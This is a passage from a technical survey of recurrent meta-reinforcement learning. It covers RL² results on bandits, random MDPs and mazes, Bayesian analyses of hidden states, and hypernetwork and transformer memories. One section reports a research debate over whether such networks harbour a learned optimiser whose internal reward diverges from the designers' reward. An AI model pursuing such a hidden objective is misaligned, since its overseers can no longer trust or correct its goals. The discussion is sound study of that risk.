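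Wang and colleagues' continuous runs also contain repeated rounds, but the network can recognise them without a separate flag. In the picture-choice task, for example, a cross on the screen marks the start of each round. Their outer loop also included an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. In the bandit experiments, they reduced the bonus's weight from 1 to 0 during training, so that the agent tried many actions early but could settle on a definite strategy later.

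### Bandits: close to the best algorithms until trials get long

Duan and colleagues began with bandit problems because experts had already designed good algorithms for them. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a reward of 0 otherwise. The agent chose among 5, 10 or 50 arms and had 10, 100 or 500 pulls. Duan and colleagues compared it mainly with three well-known strategies.

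Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling, draws one plausible payout probability per arm from its belief on every pull and chooses the arm with the highest draw. UCB1, the version of UCB in these experiments, instead adds a bonus for uncertainty. It chooses the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \log t}{T_i}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the arm's average reward so far, $T_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, $t$ is the current pull, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

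The Gittins index, which John Gittins published in 1979, gives each arm a score that depends only on that arm's own record. The score is the guaranteed payment per pull that would be exactly as attractive as trying the arm, with the option of taking the payment later. Suppose an arm either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. A guaranteed payment $m$ on every pull is worth $m/(1-0.9) = 10m$. Trying the arm is worth 10 if it is the good kind. If it is the bad kind, the agent gets nothing on the first pull and then switches to the payment, which is worth $0.9 \times 10m = 9m$. The two options are equal when

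$$10m = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 9m$$

so the index is about 0.91. The arm pays only 0.5 on average, but it is worth trying before one that is certain to pay 0.9.

Always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal for independent arms with discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. Wang and colleagues wrongly describe it as optimal in the finite-horizon case. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) explains that Gittins' result does not apply to a fixed number of undiscounted pulls. On the last pull in the example above, the untested arm is worth only its average of 0.5, so an agent trained for a known number of pulls can sometimes beat the Gittins index by exploiting sooner. Duan and colleagues also had to use approximations, since the exact indices are hard to compute.

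The RL² paper tuned the competing algorithms separately for each setting and gave the Bayesian ones the true distribution of payouts, which made the comparison demanding for RL². The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits for six of the nine settings. The greedy strategy always pulls the arm with the best average so far.

| Pulls, arms | Gittins | UCB1 | Thompson | Greedy | RL² |
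|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10, 50 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100, 5 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 74.8 | 78.7 |
| 100, 50 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 64.5 | 78.0 | 84.9 |
| 500, 5 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 380.6 | 401.6 |
| 500, 50 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 402.8 | 438.9 |

With 10 pulls, clever exploration helps little, and even the greedy strategy does well. The results at 100 pulls are more impressive, because RL² learned from rewards alone to perform about as well as the Gittins index. With 500 pulls and 50 arms, RL² did clearly worse than the Gittins index. The best of 50 arms yields about 0.98 per pull on average, so an agent that knew the best arm from the start would collect about 490. The Gittins strategy fell 26 short of that because of exploration and mistakes, and RL² fell 51 short.

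Either the network could not carry out a good strategy for 500 pulls, or the outer loop had failed to find the right weights. To find out which, Duan and colleagues used supervised learning to train the same kind of network to imitate recorded choices of the Gittins strategy. On new bandits, this network performed as well as the Gittins strategy. The network could therefore store enough information, and gradient descent could find suitable weights when given the correct choice at every step. This suggests that the outer loop's reinforcement-learning algorithm was the bottleneck.

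The test doesn't show which part of the outer loop was at fault. Rewards give a much noisier training signal than correct answers do. Discounting late rewards may also have contributed, since the final score counted all 500 pulls equally.

*A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) kept TRPO as the outer-loop algorithm but changed the memory. Its network, SNAIL, could access earlier steps directly instead of carrying everything forward in a hidden state. At 500 pulls and 50 arms, SNAIL scored 442.6, closing only about 15% of the gap between RL² and the Gittins index. This small gain fits the diagnosis of Duan and colleagues. However, the choice of memory seems to matter more as trials get longer. At 1,000 pulls, SNAIL scored 889.8, compared with 847.4 for an LSTM and 944.1 for the Gittins index, closing 44% of the gap.

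### Random MDPs: a lead that disappears

Duan and colleagues tested planning as well as exploration on random MDPs with ten states and five actions. They drew the average reward for each action in each state from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the transition probabilities from a flat Dirichlet distribution.

The competing algorithms estimate the MDP from experience and plan with the estimate. PSRL uses posterior sampling, drawing a new MDP at the start of each episode. OPSRL is a more optimistic version of PSRL. BEB adds a bonus for states and actions the agent has rarely tried.

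| Total reward after | 10 episodes | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 156.2 | 445.7 | 936.1 | 1428.8 | 1913.7 |
| OPSRL | 144.1 | 425.2 | 930.7 | 1449.2 | 1973.9 |
| BEB | 150.2 | 427.8 | 917.8 | 1422.6 | 1935.1 |
| PSRL | 138.1 | 408.8 | 904.4 | 1417.1 | 1939.5 |
| Random actions | 100.1 | 250.2 | 499.7 | 749.9 | 999.4 |

RL² led at 10, 25 and 50 episodes, but OPSRL overtook it by 75, and at 100 all three planning algorithms in the table were ahead of it. Duan and colleagues attribute the early lead to the shortage of data, since ten episodes provide only 100 steps, far too few to estimate the whole MDP. (They count 140 unknown quantities, but their description implies 500: an average reward and nine free transition probabilities for each of the 50 combinations of state and action.) RL² had trained on trials of exactly the tested length, so it could learn to stop exploring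 early and use what it had found. They attribute the later reversal to the outer loop, whose learning problem gets harder as trials get longer.

Bhatia and colleagues repeated the experiment but replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the attention-based architecture behind large language models, and TRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a newer, simpler method that also keeps each policy update small. When trials went beyond 500 steps, their RL² still got worse relative to an agent that knew the MDP. Five hundred steps equal 50 of Duan and colleagues' episodes, which is close to the point where the original RL² lost its lead.

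### Mazes: remembering a goal seen through a camera

In the third experiment, the agent saw only small first-person images of a 3D maze. It received a reward of 1 for finding a target and lost 0.04 per time step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. A useful move, such as turning a corner, took about five low-level actions in the right combination, and the agent had to learn these combinations from scratch.

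In the 5×5 mazes, successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The agent reached the target in more than 99% of episodes, so the improvement doesn't come from excluding more failed runs from the second average. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second run was no longer than the first. Mishra and colleagues found that a random agent took about 188 steps per episode in small mazes and did not improve between episodes.

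The result was weaker in the larger 9×9 mazes, which the agent had never seen in training. The average fell from 180.1 steps in the first episode to 151.8 in the second, and 71.4% of second episodes were no longer than the first. Duan and colleagues also let the agent continue for five episodes, although training trials had only two. In the three extra episodes in the small mazes, it took 42.6 to 43.9 steps per episode, keeping most of its advantage over the first episode but not improving further.

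The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again in the second episode. On their project page, Duan and colleagues call this behaviour "very occasional" and show a run in which the agent glimpsed the target, failed to react and wandered back and forth. Forgetting makes the second episode as long as the first or longer, though in a few such cases the agent may instead have found the target quickly the first time by luck.

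Duan and colleagues expected a better outer-loop algorithm to help here too, but the agent's memory also matters. With the same outer-loop algorithm, SNAIL cut its average from 50.3 to 34.8 steps in the small mazes and from 140.5 to 105.9 in the large ones. Mishra and colleagues observed that the LSTM agent had more trouble remembering the goal.

### Lucky and unlucky seeds

The maze results come from the best of several training runs. Duan and colleagues report that performance varied greatly with the random initial weights, so a typical run would have done worse. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with their picture-choice task. They repeated training with 100 random seeds, which determine the initial weights and other random choices. Even with the best settings, a single LSTM reached the highest possible performance on only 26% of the seeds, and two stacked LSTMs did so on 43%.

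For their two-armed bandits, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 combinations of learning rate and discount factor and reported the average of the best five. They chose the five on one half of the test episodes and measured them on the other half, so the scores are fair estimates for those five agents. But someone who trains one agent once, without such a search, should expect a lower score. A run that stays at a low score may have had an unlucky start, and the only way to distinguish this from a mistake in the set-up is to repeat the training several times.

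### Gradients over long trials

One source of instability is the backward calculation through the trial. The effect of an early hidden state $h_k$ on a later one $h_t$ is a product with one factor for every step between them:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = \prod_{i=k+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

If each step shrinks the signal by 5%, less than 1% remains after 100 steps, and the network barely learns to store information for that long. A signal that instead grows by 5% per step becomes more than a hundred times larger, and a single update can ruin the policy. Beck and colleagues add that recurrent networks are especially hard to optimise in RL, where the training signal is already noisy.

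Duan and colleagues chose GRUs to reduce these problems. They also initialised the weights between successive hidden states as an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of any vector it multiplies and so helps keep the signal stable at the start of training.

Another common remedy is to backpropagate gradients over fewer steps. In the picture-choice task, Wang and colleagues used at most 100 steps, although a trial could last 3,600. The hidden state still carried information through the whole trial, but no update could directly link a choice to something the agent had seen more than 100 steps earlier. A skilled agent needed 20 to 30 steps per round, so 100 steps covered at least three rounds, enough to learn to remember the rewarded picture from one round to the next. The same limit would be too short for a task whose first useful clue came 500 steps before the agent needed it.

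The best sequence length depends on the task. When Ni and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run at an unknown target speed, extending the sequences from 64 steps to 400 improved the return from −85.2 to −74.6. For a walking robot that could observe its velocity but not its position, the return more than doubled when they shortened the sequences from 64 steps to 5. Ni and colleagues recommend starting with a medium length.

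They also found that the value estimate can disrupt the policy's memory. In a simple task with a goal on a semicircle, an agent whose policy and value estimate shared one recurrent network failed to learn, while an agent with separate networks succeeded. The gradients from the two parts differed greatly in size, so the value estimate's errors probably dominated the updates to the shared weights. Comparing the sizes of the two gradients during training would reveal this problem.

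The result seems to conflict with the earlier papers. Wang and colleagues always shared the network, and Duan and colleagues found that sharing made training more stable in the mazes. Several differences may explain this. Wang and colleagues multiplied the value estimate's loss by 0.05 in most experiments, which limited its influence. In the mazes, the policy and the value estimate both had to learn to interpret images and could benefit from learning this together. Ni and colleagues also used a different class of outer-loop algorithm, which reuses data from older versions of the policy.

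### Improving the outer loop

A recurrent policy can look weak or strong depending on its components. Hoppmann and Scholz report that in several published comparisons on simulated robots, RL² improved slightly at first and then barely improved further. They also note that it works better with PPO than with the original TRPO. Ni and colleagues argue that many earlier studies had tested poor implementations. With separate networks, suitable inputs and a more recent outer-loop algorithm, their recurrent policy roughly matched or outperformed specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments, not all of them meta-RL problems. It still performed worse than VariBAD, which trains an extra network to infer the task, when a simulated ant or humanoid had to run in an unknown direction.

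Current practice still follows the original method closely. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes training with PPO and GAE on trials of two to five episodes, with a hidden state that resets only between trials. One of its two memory networks is a GRU. *METTA* (2026) replaces the usual memory for long trials with few rewards, using one that takes much less compute to train than a transformer.

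Other remedies correct how the outer loop values exploration. An agent that can't yet exploit well undervalues exploration, as in Norman and Clune's bandit. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) analyses how this slows learning and trains exploration and exploitation separately, much as First-Explore does.

The outer loop can also start with too much exploration. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) trained a recurrent agent on ten-pull bandits in which one arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. At first the agent kept trying both arms for too long, and it learned to settle on one only gradually. An additional reward based on changes in a measure of progress sped this up. With a cruder bonus that directly rewarded repeated pulls, training never reached the best strategy, because if the bad arm happened to give a reward first, the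 agent collected more bonus by staying with it.

Bhatia and colleagues reduced how much the network has to compute with a method called RL³. At every step of a trial, a conventional RL algorithm estimates the value of each action from the data so far. The network receives these estimates and the number of times the agent has tried each action, alongside its usual inputs. This summary stays the same size as the trial gets longer, and it becomes more accurate. It was nearly sufficient on its own in 5-armed bandits, where a network with no memory that received only the estimates and counts scored 391.8 after 500 pulls, compared with 392.1 for RL².

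On the random MDPs, RL³ kept improving in the long trials where RL² got worse. On 13×13 grids, it matched RL²'s final performance with 30% of the training updates. RL³ is less simple and general than RL² because its conventional algorithm builds a table of the environment's transitions and rewards and plans with it. This means RL³ is not purely model-free, and in this form it suits only problems with a limited number of discrete states. On the larger grids, it also doubled the computing time per trial, although a coarser table cut the increase to 10% and kept most of the benefit.

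## Testing what learning rule a recurrent policy has acquired

A recurrent policy that scores well on new tasks may have learned something close to a general learning algorithm, or only a few rules that happen to suit its training tasks. To find out which, researchers compare the trained network's choices with those of known algorithms and examine its hidden state. On small problems, where researchers can calculate the best possible behaviour, trained networks come very close to it. There is much less evidence on larger problems.

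### Learning with frozen weights

The basic test, called meta-testing, is to freeze the network's weights and run it on new tasks, so that any learning within a trial must take place in the hidden state. Wang and colleagues tested their agents this way. They also discuss a navigation experiment by Piotr Mirowski and others that included a network without memory as a control. Between trials, the goal moved at random to one of four alcoves in a maze. An agent with two stacked LSTMs took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits, while the control did not get faster.

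Such a test shows that the agent learns, but many rules could produce the improvement. To see whether the learned rule depends on the training tasks, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five families of two-armed bandits and tested them on all five, with 100 pulls per trial. In one family, the two payout probabilities were independent. In the other four they were correlated, with $p_2 = 1 - p_1$, so a reward from one arm was also evidence against the other. In the "easy" family $p_1$ was 0.1 or 0.9, in "medium" 0.25 or 0.75, in "hard" 0.4 or 0.6, and in "uniform" anything from 0 to 1.

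The agent trained on independent arms beat Thompson sampling and UCB on those arms, but not the Gittins index. Agents trained on correlated arms did about as well as the Gittins index on correlated arms, and better than the agent trained on independent ones. They did worse than that agent on independent arms because the outer loop had built the correlation into the way they learned.

We can work out what the agents should have learned. When the arms are correlated, a reward from arm 1 and a failure on arm 2 are equally strong evidence for arm 1. The agent learns the same amount whichever arm it pulls, so it never has to explore. The best strategy is to count the evidence for each arm and pull the arm with more. This rule can fail badly on independent arms. If the arms give rewards 30% and 10% of the time, failures on the better arm make the agent switch to the worse one, failures there make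 it switch back, and it never settles.

The counting rule is optimal in all four correlated families, which helps explain why agents trained on easy or medium bandits also did well on uniform ones. On hard bandits, they matched or slightly beat the agents trained on hard bandits. But the agents trained on hard bandits generalised poorly to the other correlated families, probably because they had learned the rule less well. One reward changes the odds between the arms by a factor of 9 on an easy bandit but only 1.5 on a hard one, so training on hard bandits gives the outer loop a much weaker signal. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty of the training problem may be the cause.

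### A learning rate that follows the environment

In another experiment, the payout probabilities changed during each trial, slowly in some and quickly in others. The agent had to infer the speed from its rewards. When the probabilities change quickly, old rewards soon become outdated, so a good learner relies more on recent ones.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of animal learning, expresses this reliance as a learning rate $\alpha$. After each reward $r$, it adjusts the estimated value $V$ of an action:

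$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (r - V)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, each reward counts half as much as the one after it. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it counts nine tenths as much, so the estimate reflects a longer stretch of the past.

The trained agent had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla–Wagner learner with the best single learning rate, 0.5. Wang and colleagues then fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to the agent's choices in blocks of ten trials. A model with a separate learning rate for each block described the choices better than a model with one rate, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The fitted rate was higher when payouts changed quickly. As a check, they fitted the same models to the fixed-rate learner's choices, and letting the rate vary did not improve the fit.

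This is good evidence that the agent adjusts how fast it learns, but it does not show that the network calculates the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Allowing for occasional random choices improved the fit further, which suggested to Wang and colleagues that the learned algorithm was somewhat different from that rule. An agent that inferred the speed of change using Bayes' rule would also appear to have a variable learning rate.

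### Learning from a single outcome

In 1949 Harry Harlow gave monkeys repeated choices between two objects, one of which always covered food. After a set number of rounds, he replaced both objects. With enough practice, the monkeys needed only one round to learn which of two new objects to choose.

Wang and colleagues adapted this into their picture-choice task. In each round, the agent turned its view to a cross on a simulated screen and then to one of two pictures, earning 1 for the rewarded picture and −1 for the other. The pictures stayed the same for up to ten rounds but changed sides at random, so remembering a direction did not help. On pictures absent from training, a successful agent guessed in the first round and then always chose the rewarded picture, whether or not its guess had been right. Training produced this ability in only 43% of seeds with two stacked LSTMs and 26% with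 one.

The same kind of agent also solved a harder version, in which every round paired one recurring picture with a new one. The agent had to choose the recurring picture in some trials and avoid it in others. When it had to avoid the recurring picture, it had to choose one it had never seen, so returning to rewarded pictures would not have been enough.

### Choices that look like planning

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-based from model-free learning. In Wang and colleagues' version, each trial starts in state $S_1$. Action $a_1$ leads to $S_2$ with probability 0.75 and to $S_3$ with probability 0.25, and action $a_2$ reverses these probabilities. One of $S_2$ and $S_3$ gives a reward 90% of the time, and the other gives one 10% of the time. The better state can change between trials, but the transition probabilities stay fixed.

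The usual analysis measures the stay probability, or how often the agent repeats its first action after each kind of round. Suppose the agent chooses $a_1$, lands in $S_3$ through a rare transition and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits $a_1$ and tends to repeat it. A model-based learner raises its estimate of $S_3$'s value and switches to $a_2$, which usually leads there.

| Previous round | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
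|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) showed that planning brings no advantage in the original version of the two-step task, which was designed for human subjects. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) reports simulations in which a planner earned a reward in 55.7% of rounds and a model-free learner in 55.8%. Wang and colleagues modified the task to make planning more worthwhile. Their agent then showed the model-based pattern, even though it had been trained with a model-free algorithm.

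However, Akam and colleagues had already shown that agents can produce this pattern without planning, that is, without considering where their actions would lead. One of their simulated agents followed fixed habits. In the notation above, it chose $a_1$ after a reward in $S_2$ or no reward in $S_3$, and $a_2$ otherwise. Another kept a running estimate of which second state was better, and took one fixed action when the estimate favored $S_2$ and another when it favored $S_3$.

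Akam and colleagues also found that a statistical artifact can make even a simple model-free learner show part of the model-based pattern if the task makes one action clearly better. When the learner strongly prefers an action, that action is usually the better one, and the better action more often leads to a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. The learner then repeats its choice because of the preference it already had. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the effect in most of their simulations.

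Another test measures how earlier rounds affect the agent's choices. The agent with fixed habits responds only to the last round, whereas a planner also responds to earlier rounds, though less to older ones. The agent that estimates the better state also responds to earlier rounds, and Akam and colleagues could distinguish it from a planner only by fitting full models of both to its choices. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the common and rare transitions sometimes swap. A fixed link between $S_2$ and $a_1$ then fails, but planning still works.

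In Wang and colleagues' task, an agent can behave optimally by estimating which state is better. The transition probabilities are the same in every trial, so they cancel out of Bayes' rule. Each reward in $S_2$ or unrewarded visit to $S_3$ multiplies the odds that $S_2$ is the better state by 9. The agent only needs to choose $a_1$ when $S_2$ is more likely to be better and $a_2$ when $S_3$ is. The fixed weights can store this mapping. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network used a suitable representation of the state instead of explicit planning.

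In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained a recurrent agent on a two-step task in which the better state changed occasionally. They plotted how much each outcome changed the agent's preference against how strong that preference already was. Different algorithms give different curves. In a related task, for example, a reward for the less favoured action greatly changed a model-free learner's preference but hardly changed that of a confident Bayesian learner. The trained agent's curves resembled those of a Bayesian learner and differed from those of model-based RL. The match was not exact, because the size of each change also depended slightly on the agent's earlier history.

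### Why training should produce Bayesian behaviour

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* explains why this resemblance is expected. Suppose a network is trained to predict coin flips. Each trial uses a new coin whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network receives only the flips, not the probability. Many training sequences will begin with heads, tails, heads. Coins that favour heads produce this beginning more often than coins that favour tails, so they are more common among these sequences, in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. Averaged over these sequences, the next flip is heads three fifths of the time.

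To minimise its average loss, the network must therefore predict heads with probability 3/5. This is also the Bayesian prediction, which averages over every possible coin $\theta$ according to its probability given the earlier flips $x_{<t}$:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

The network never has to carry out this calculation. It only has to fit the results of random sampling.

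The rule learned by an agent that acts depends on its training signal. A network trained to imitate an expert who knows the task becomes a Thompson sampler, because it learns how likely each action is to be the expert's. A network trained to maximise reward over the whole trial can at best become Bayes-optimal. Only reward maximisation gives the agent a reason to use the informative arm of the 11-armed bandit.

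By the same argument, the hidden state must store at least the numbers of heads and tails so far, because the best prediction for a coin depends only on these counts. They are a sufficient statistic, a summary that leaves out nothing relevant. Training does not penalise the network for storing more, such as the order of the flips.

### Comparison with exact Bayesian agents

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both predictions on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. They trained ten LSTM networks per task, with trials of 20 steps. On the prediction tasks, they compared the networks' outputs directly with those of the Bayesian agents. On the bandits, they compared expected rewards, because different choices can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents. The ten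 networks behaved differently early in training and then converged on the same solution.

The benchmark for the bandits was the Gittins index, which in fixed-length trials is close to the Bayes-optimal policy but not identical to it.

To compare how the LSTM and the Bayesian agent work internally, Mikulik and colleagues trained a small translator network to convert the LSTM's hidden state into the statistics the Bayesian agent would have after the same history. They then checked whether the Bayesian agent, starting from the translated state, gave the same output as the LSTM. They also ran the test in reverse, translating Bayesian states into LSTM states.

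Translating the LSTM's states into the Bayesian agent's states worked well, but the reverse was less reliable. The Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because both sequences contain two heads and one tail. The LSTM may be in a different state after each, and the counts alone don't determine which state a translator should produce. Mikulik and colleagues therefore concluded that the networks probably store more than they need. The traces of earlier history that Ji-An and colleagues found fit this explanation.

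In the bandits, the translator could often recover the Bayesian statistics from the hidden states of untrained control networks about as accurately as from those of trained networks. A large random recurrent network tends to map each history to a different state, so the state contains the information even though the network doesn't use it. Decoding a belief from a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned to hold that belief, and matching outputs are better evidence.

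### Do hidden states behave like beliefs?

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested whether an RL² agent's hidden state carries beliefs about the task between episodes. They compared the agent with a control agent that lost its hidden state after every episode but was told the task's identity from the second episode on. If the hidden state served only to identify the task, the two should behave alike, and they did. In a bandit where one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, both averaged 9.5 rewards in ten pulls. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second.

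The result fits the belief hypothesis, but the experiment was a weak test of it. Each environment had only two tasks, and a single observation could identify the current one, so the agent never had to weigh conflicting evidence. In the bandit, as in the 11-armed one, the previous action and reward were enough to identify the best arm without a hidden state.

Alver and Precup use the same idea to explain why RL² performs poorly when rewards are sparse. They argue that the agent cannot update its belief without a reward. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent also gets evidence from searching without finding a reward, as in the search around the circle. Sparse rewards also give the outer loop little to learn from, which may matter more.

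De Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, examined how uncertain these beliefs are. An ordinary hidden state is a single point, so they placed a bell-shaped distribution around it and estimated its width from how sensitive the network was to changes in that state. As evidence accumulates, a correct belief becomes less uncertain and changes less with each update. On five-armed bandits and a 5×5 grid, the estimated uncertainty fell, but the differences between successive beliefs grew. They concluded that the networks were overconfident and never settled on a stable estimate of the task.

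The conclusion depends partly on their approximation. The version that gave this result adds precision at every step, so some of the fall in uncertainty is built in. The other versions they tried on already trained networks were uninformative. A hidden state may also keep changing for harmless reasons, such as counting the steps left in the trial. The ordinary recurrent network still achieved high returns, so an agent can act well even if its hidden state is a poor measure of its uncertainty. Someone who wants the agent to recognise unfamiliar tasks should not rely on that measure.

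### When the theory fails

The Bayesian argument assumes that training finds the best policy for its objective, which *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* calls a very strong assumption. The assumption failed on Duan and colleagues' 500-pull bandits, where RL² did worse than the Gittins strategy even though the same kind of network could learn to imitate that strategy. An agent that stops exploring early in training, as in Norman and Clune's bandit, also ends up far from Bayes-optimal.

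The network also needs enough memory. Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with networks that received only the last few steps as input, and performance fell sharply when the window was short. In some tasks, performance recovered almost fully with a window as long as the trial, but in others it levelled off. How much a network must store depends on the regularities in the task. After twenty coin flips, a network that needs only the number of heads must distinguish 21 possible totals. If the order also mattered, it would have to distinguish more than a million sequences, and that number would double with every further flip.

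Even a perfect Bayesian agent can fail outside the training distribution, because no evidence can raise the probability of a task to which it gave zero probability at the start. A trained network has the further problem that training never determined how its hidden state should respond to unfamiliar inputs or to trials longer than those it was trained on, so its behaviour there depends on how well it extrapolates. Mikulik and colleagues' networks still did well at 30 steps after training on 20, but Alver and Precup cite an RL² agent that learned to make a simulated ant run forwards and could not make it run backwards.

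### Is there an optimiser inside?

Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether such a network contains a learned optimiser with its own objective or only tracks statistics about the task. Those who expect an optimiser argue that the outer loop can use an outcome only after the agent has acted, so if good actions require learning within the trial, the network must do that learning itself. When the outer loop's rewards are sparse, the network might develop an internal reward that gives faster feedback, and this could differ from the reward its designers chose. Sceptics reply that a network can respond to evidence without containing an RL algorithm. A bandit agent has to track each arm's record, and a hidden state can do this more flexibly than gradient steps on the weights, so memory would be useful even if the outer loop updated the weights after every observation. The experiments on small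 tasks fit the sceptics' view, since counts and a fixed mapping from counts to actions would explain most of the behaviour. But an optimiser could produce the same choices, and a network gains little from developing one on small tasks. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* warns that meta-learning can also arise unintentionally when an agent with limited memory trains on a single stream of data, and that designers then have little control over what it learns.

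## Choosing the memory network and scaling up the range of tasks

Any network that takes in a history of states, actions and rewards can replace the GRU or LSTM in a recurrent meta-learner. Transformers clearly do better when the agent must recall one moment from hundreds or thousands of steps earlier. On shorter problems, a recurrent network can still compete if the policy makes better use of the memory. The range of training tasks also matters. DeepMind scaled up RL² by training a large transformer on billions of tasks. The resulting agent learns unfamiliar tasks in a 3D world within a few attempts, about as fast as human players.

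### What each network stores and costs

A GRU compresses the whole history into a fixed number of values, so in Duan and colleagues' mazes the target's position had to survive every later update. A transformer instead keeps a separate entry for each step in its context window, the stretch of history it can access. At step $t$ it computes a query $q_t$ and compares it with a key $k_i$ for each step $i$ so far. The better the match, the more weight the corresponding value $v_i$ gets in the output:

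$$z_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in a query. An agent back at the start of the maze can form a query that matches the step where it found the target and retrieve the target's position. The network still has to learn suitable queries and keys, but the gradient reaches that earlier step directly instead of through a product of hundreds of factors.

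One drawback is that computation grows roughly with the square of the trial's length. A trial of 100 steps takes about 5,000 comparisons between steps, and a trial of 10,000 steps takes 50 million. The network also loses anything older than its window.

A recurrent hypernetwork uses the GRU's hidden state to compute the weights of a second, smaller network, which chooses the action. Two tasks can therefore have quite different policies. RL², by contrast, feeds the hidden state to a policy with fixed weights.

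| | Stores | Cost of each new step | Main difficulty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU or LSTM | A fixed number of values | Constant | Gradients that shrink or grow over long trials |
| Transformer | An entry for every step in its window | Grows with the window | Unstable early updates, and attention that narrows to a few steps |
| Recurrent hypernetwork | A fixed number of values | Constant but higher, because it computes a whole set of policy weights | Sensitivity to the initial weights |

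### Recurrent hypernetworks

Ni and colleagues found that plain recurrent policies were competitive with specialised methods, but their comparison included only one method designed for meta-RL, and they gave the recurrent policies extra tuning. In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tuned every method over the same five learning rates, with three seeds for each. They compared mainly against task-inference methods, which train part of the network to identify the current task.

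The recurrent hypernetwork achieved the highest returns on all three 5×5 grids. One grid showed the goal only at the first step of each episode, which was meant to favour task-inference methods that train directly on identifying the goal, but the hypernetwork still learned fastest. On simulated robots, it won by a wide margin when a cheetah or an ant had to discover which way to run, and by a small one when the cheetah had to match a target speed. It had no advantage on a walker whose 65 physical properties changed between tasks.

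Part of the hypernetwork's improvement comes from giving the policy's final layers direct access to the current state. In the plain recurrent policy, those layers get information about the state only through the hidden state. Beck and colleagues tried also feeding the state directly to those layers, without a hypernetwork. This improved on the plain policy and did about as well as the hypernetwork on two of the four robot problems. It also takes much less computation, because with the layer sizes they used, a hypernetwork has to output nearly 100,000 policy weights at every step. That makes it worth trying first on a weak RL² agent.

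Hypernetworks also need careful initialisation. Beck and colleagues initialised theirs to produce the same policy whatever the history, and the history began to influence the policy during training. With a standard initialisation, the hypernetwork performed poorly on the walker. Their measurements suggest that training is more stable when the policy is not too sensitive to the memory's output, but they took these measurements only on the walker.

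In *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) argue for keeping task inference separate from policy learning, because policy updates are noisy and can distort what a network learns about the task. They therefore block the policy's gradients from reaching their task-inference network. But when Beck and colleagues added a task-inference objective to a recurrent hypernetwork in a grid environment, returns were lower than when the network learned what to remember from reward alone.

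Beck and colleagues tested the hypernetwork on ML10, a set of robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. It succeeded 17.2% of the time on new kinds of task, against 13.9% for VariBAD with a hypernetwork. They drew no firm conclusion about which method was better. Three seeds can establish little here, since three runs of the same VariBAD agent ended at 3.3, 18.9 and 32.8 in a repeat of an earlier experiment.

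### Making transformers stable

Before settling on SNAIL, Mishra and colleagues tried a transformer on simple bandits and small MDPs, but training was unstable and the agent did no better than chance. In *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, Melo (2022) attributed the instability to the first updates, which can push the policy into bad behaviour. The agent then collects useless experience and may never recover. For example, a simulated cheetah that has fallen over learns little about running.

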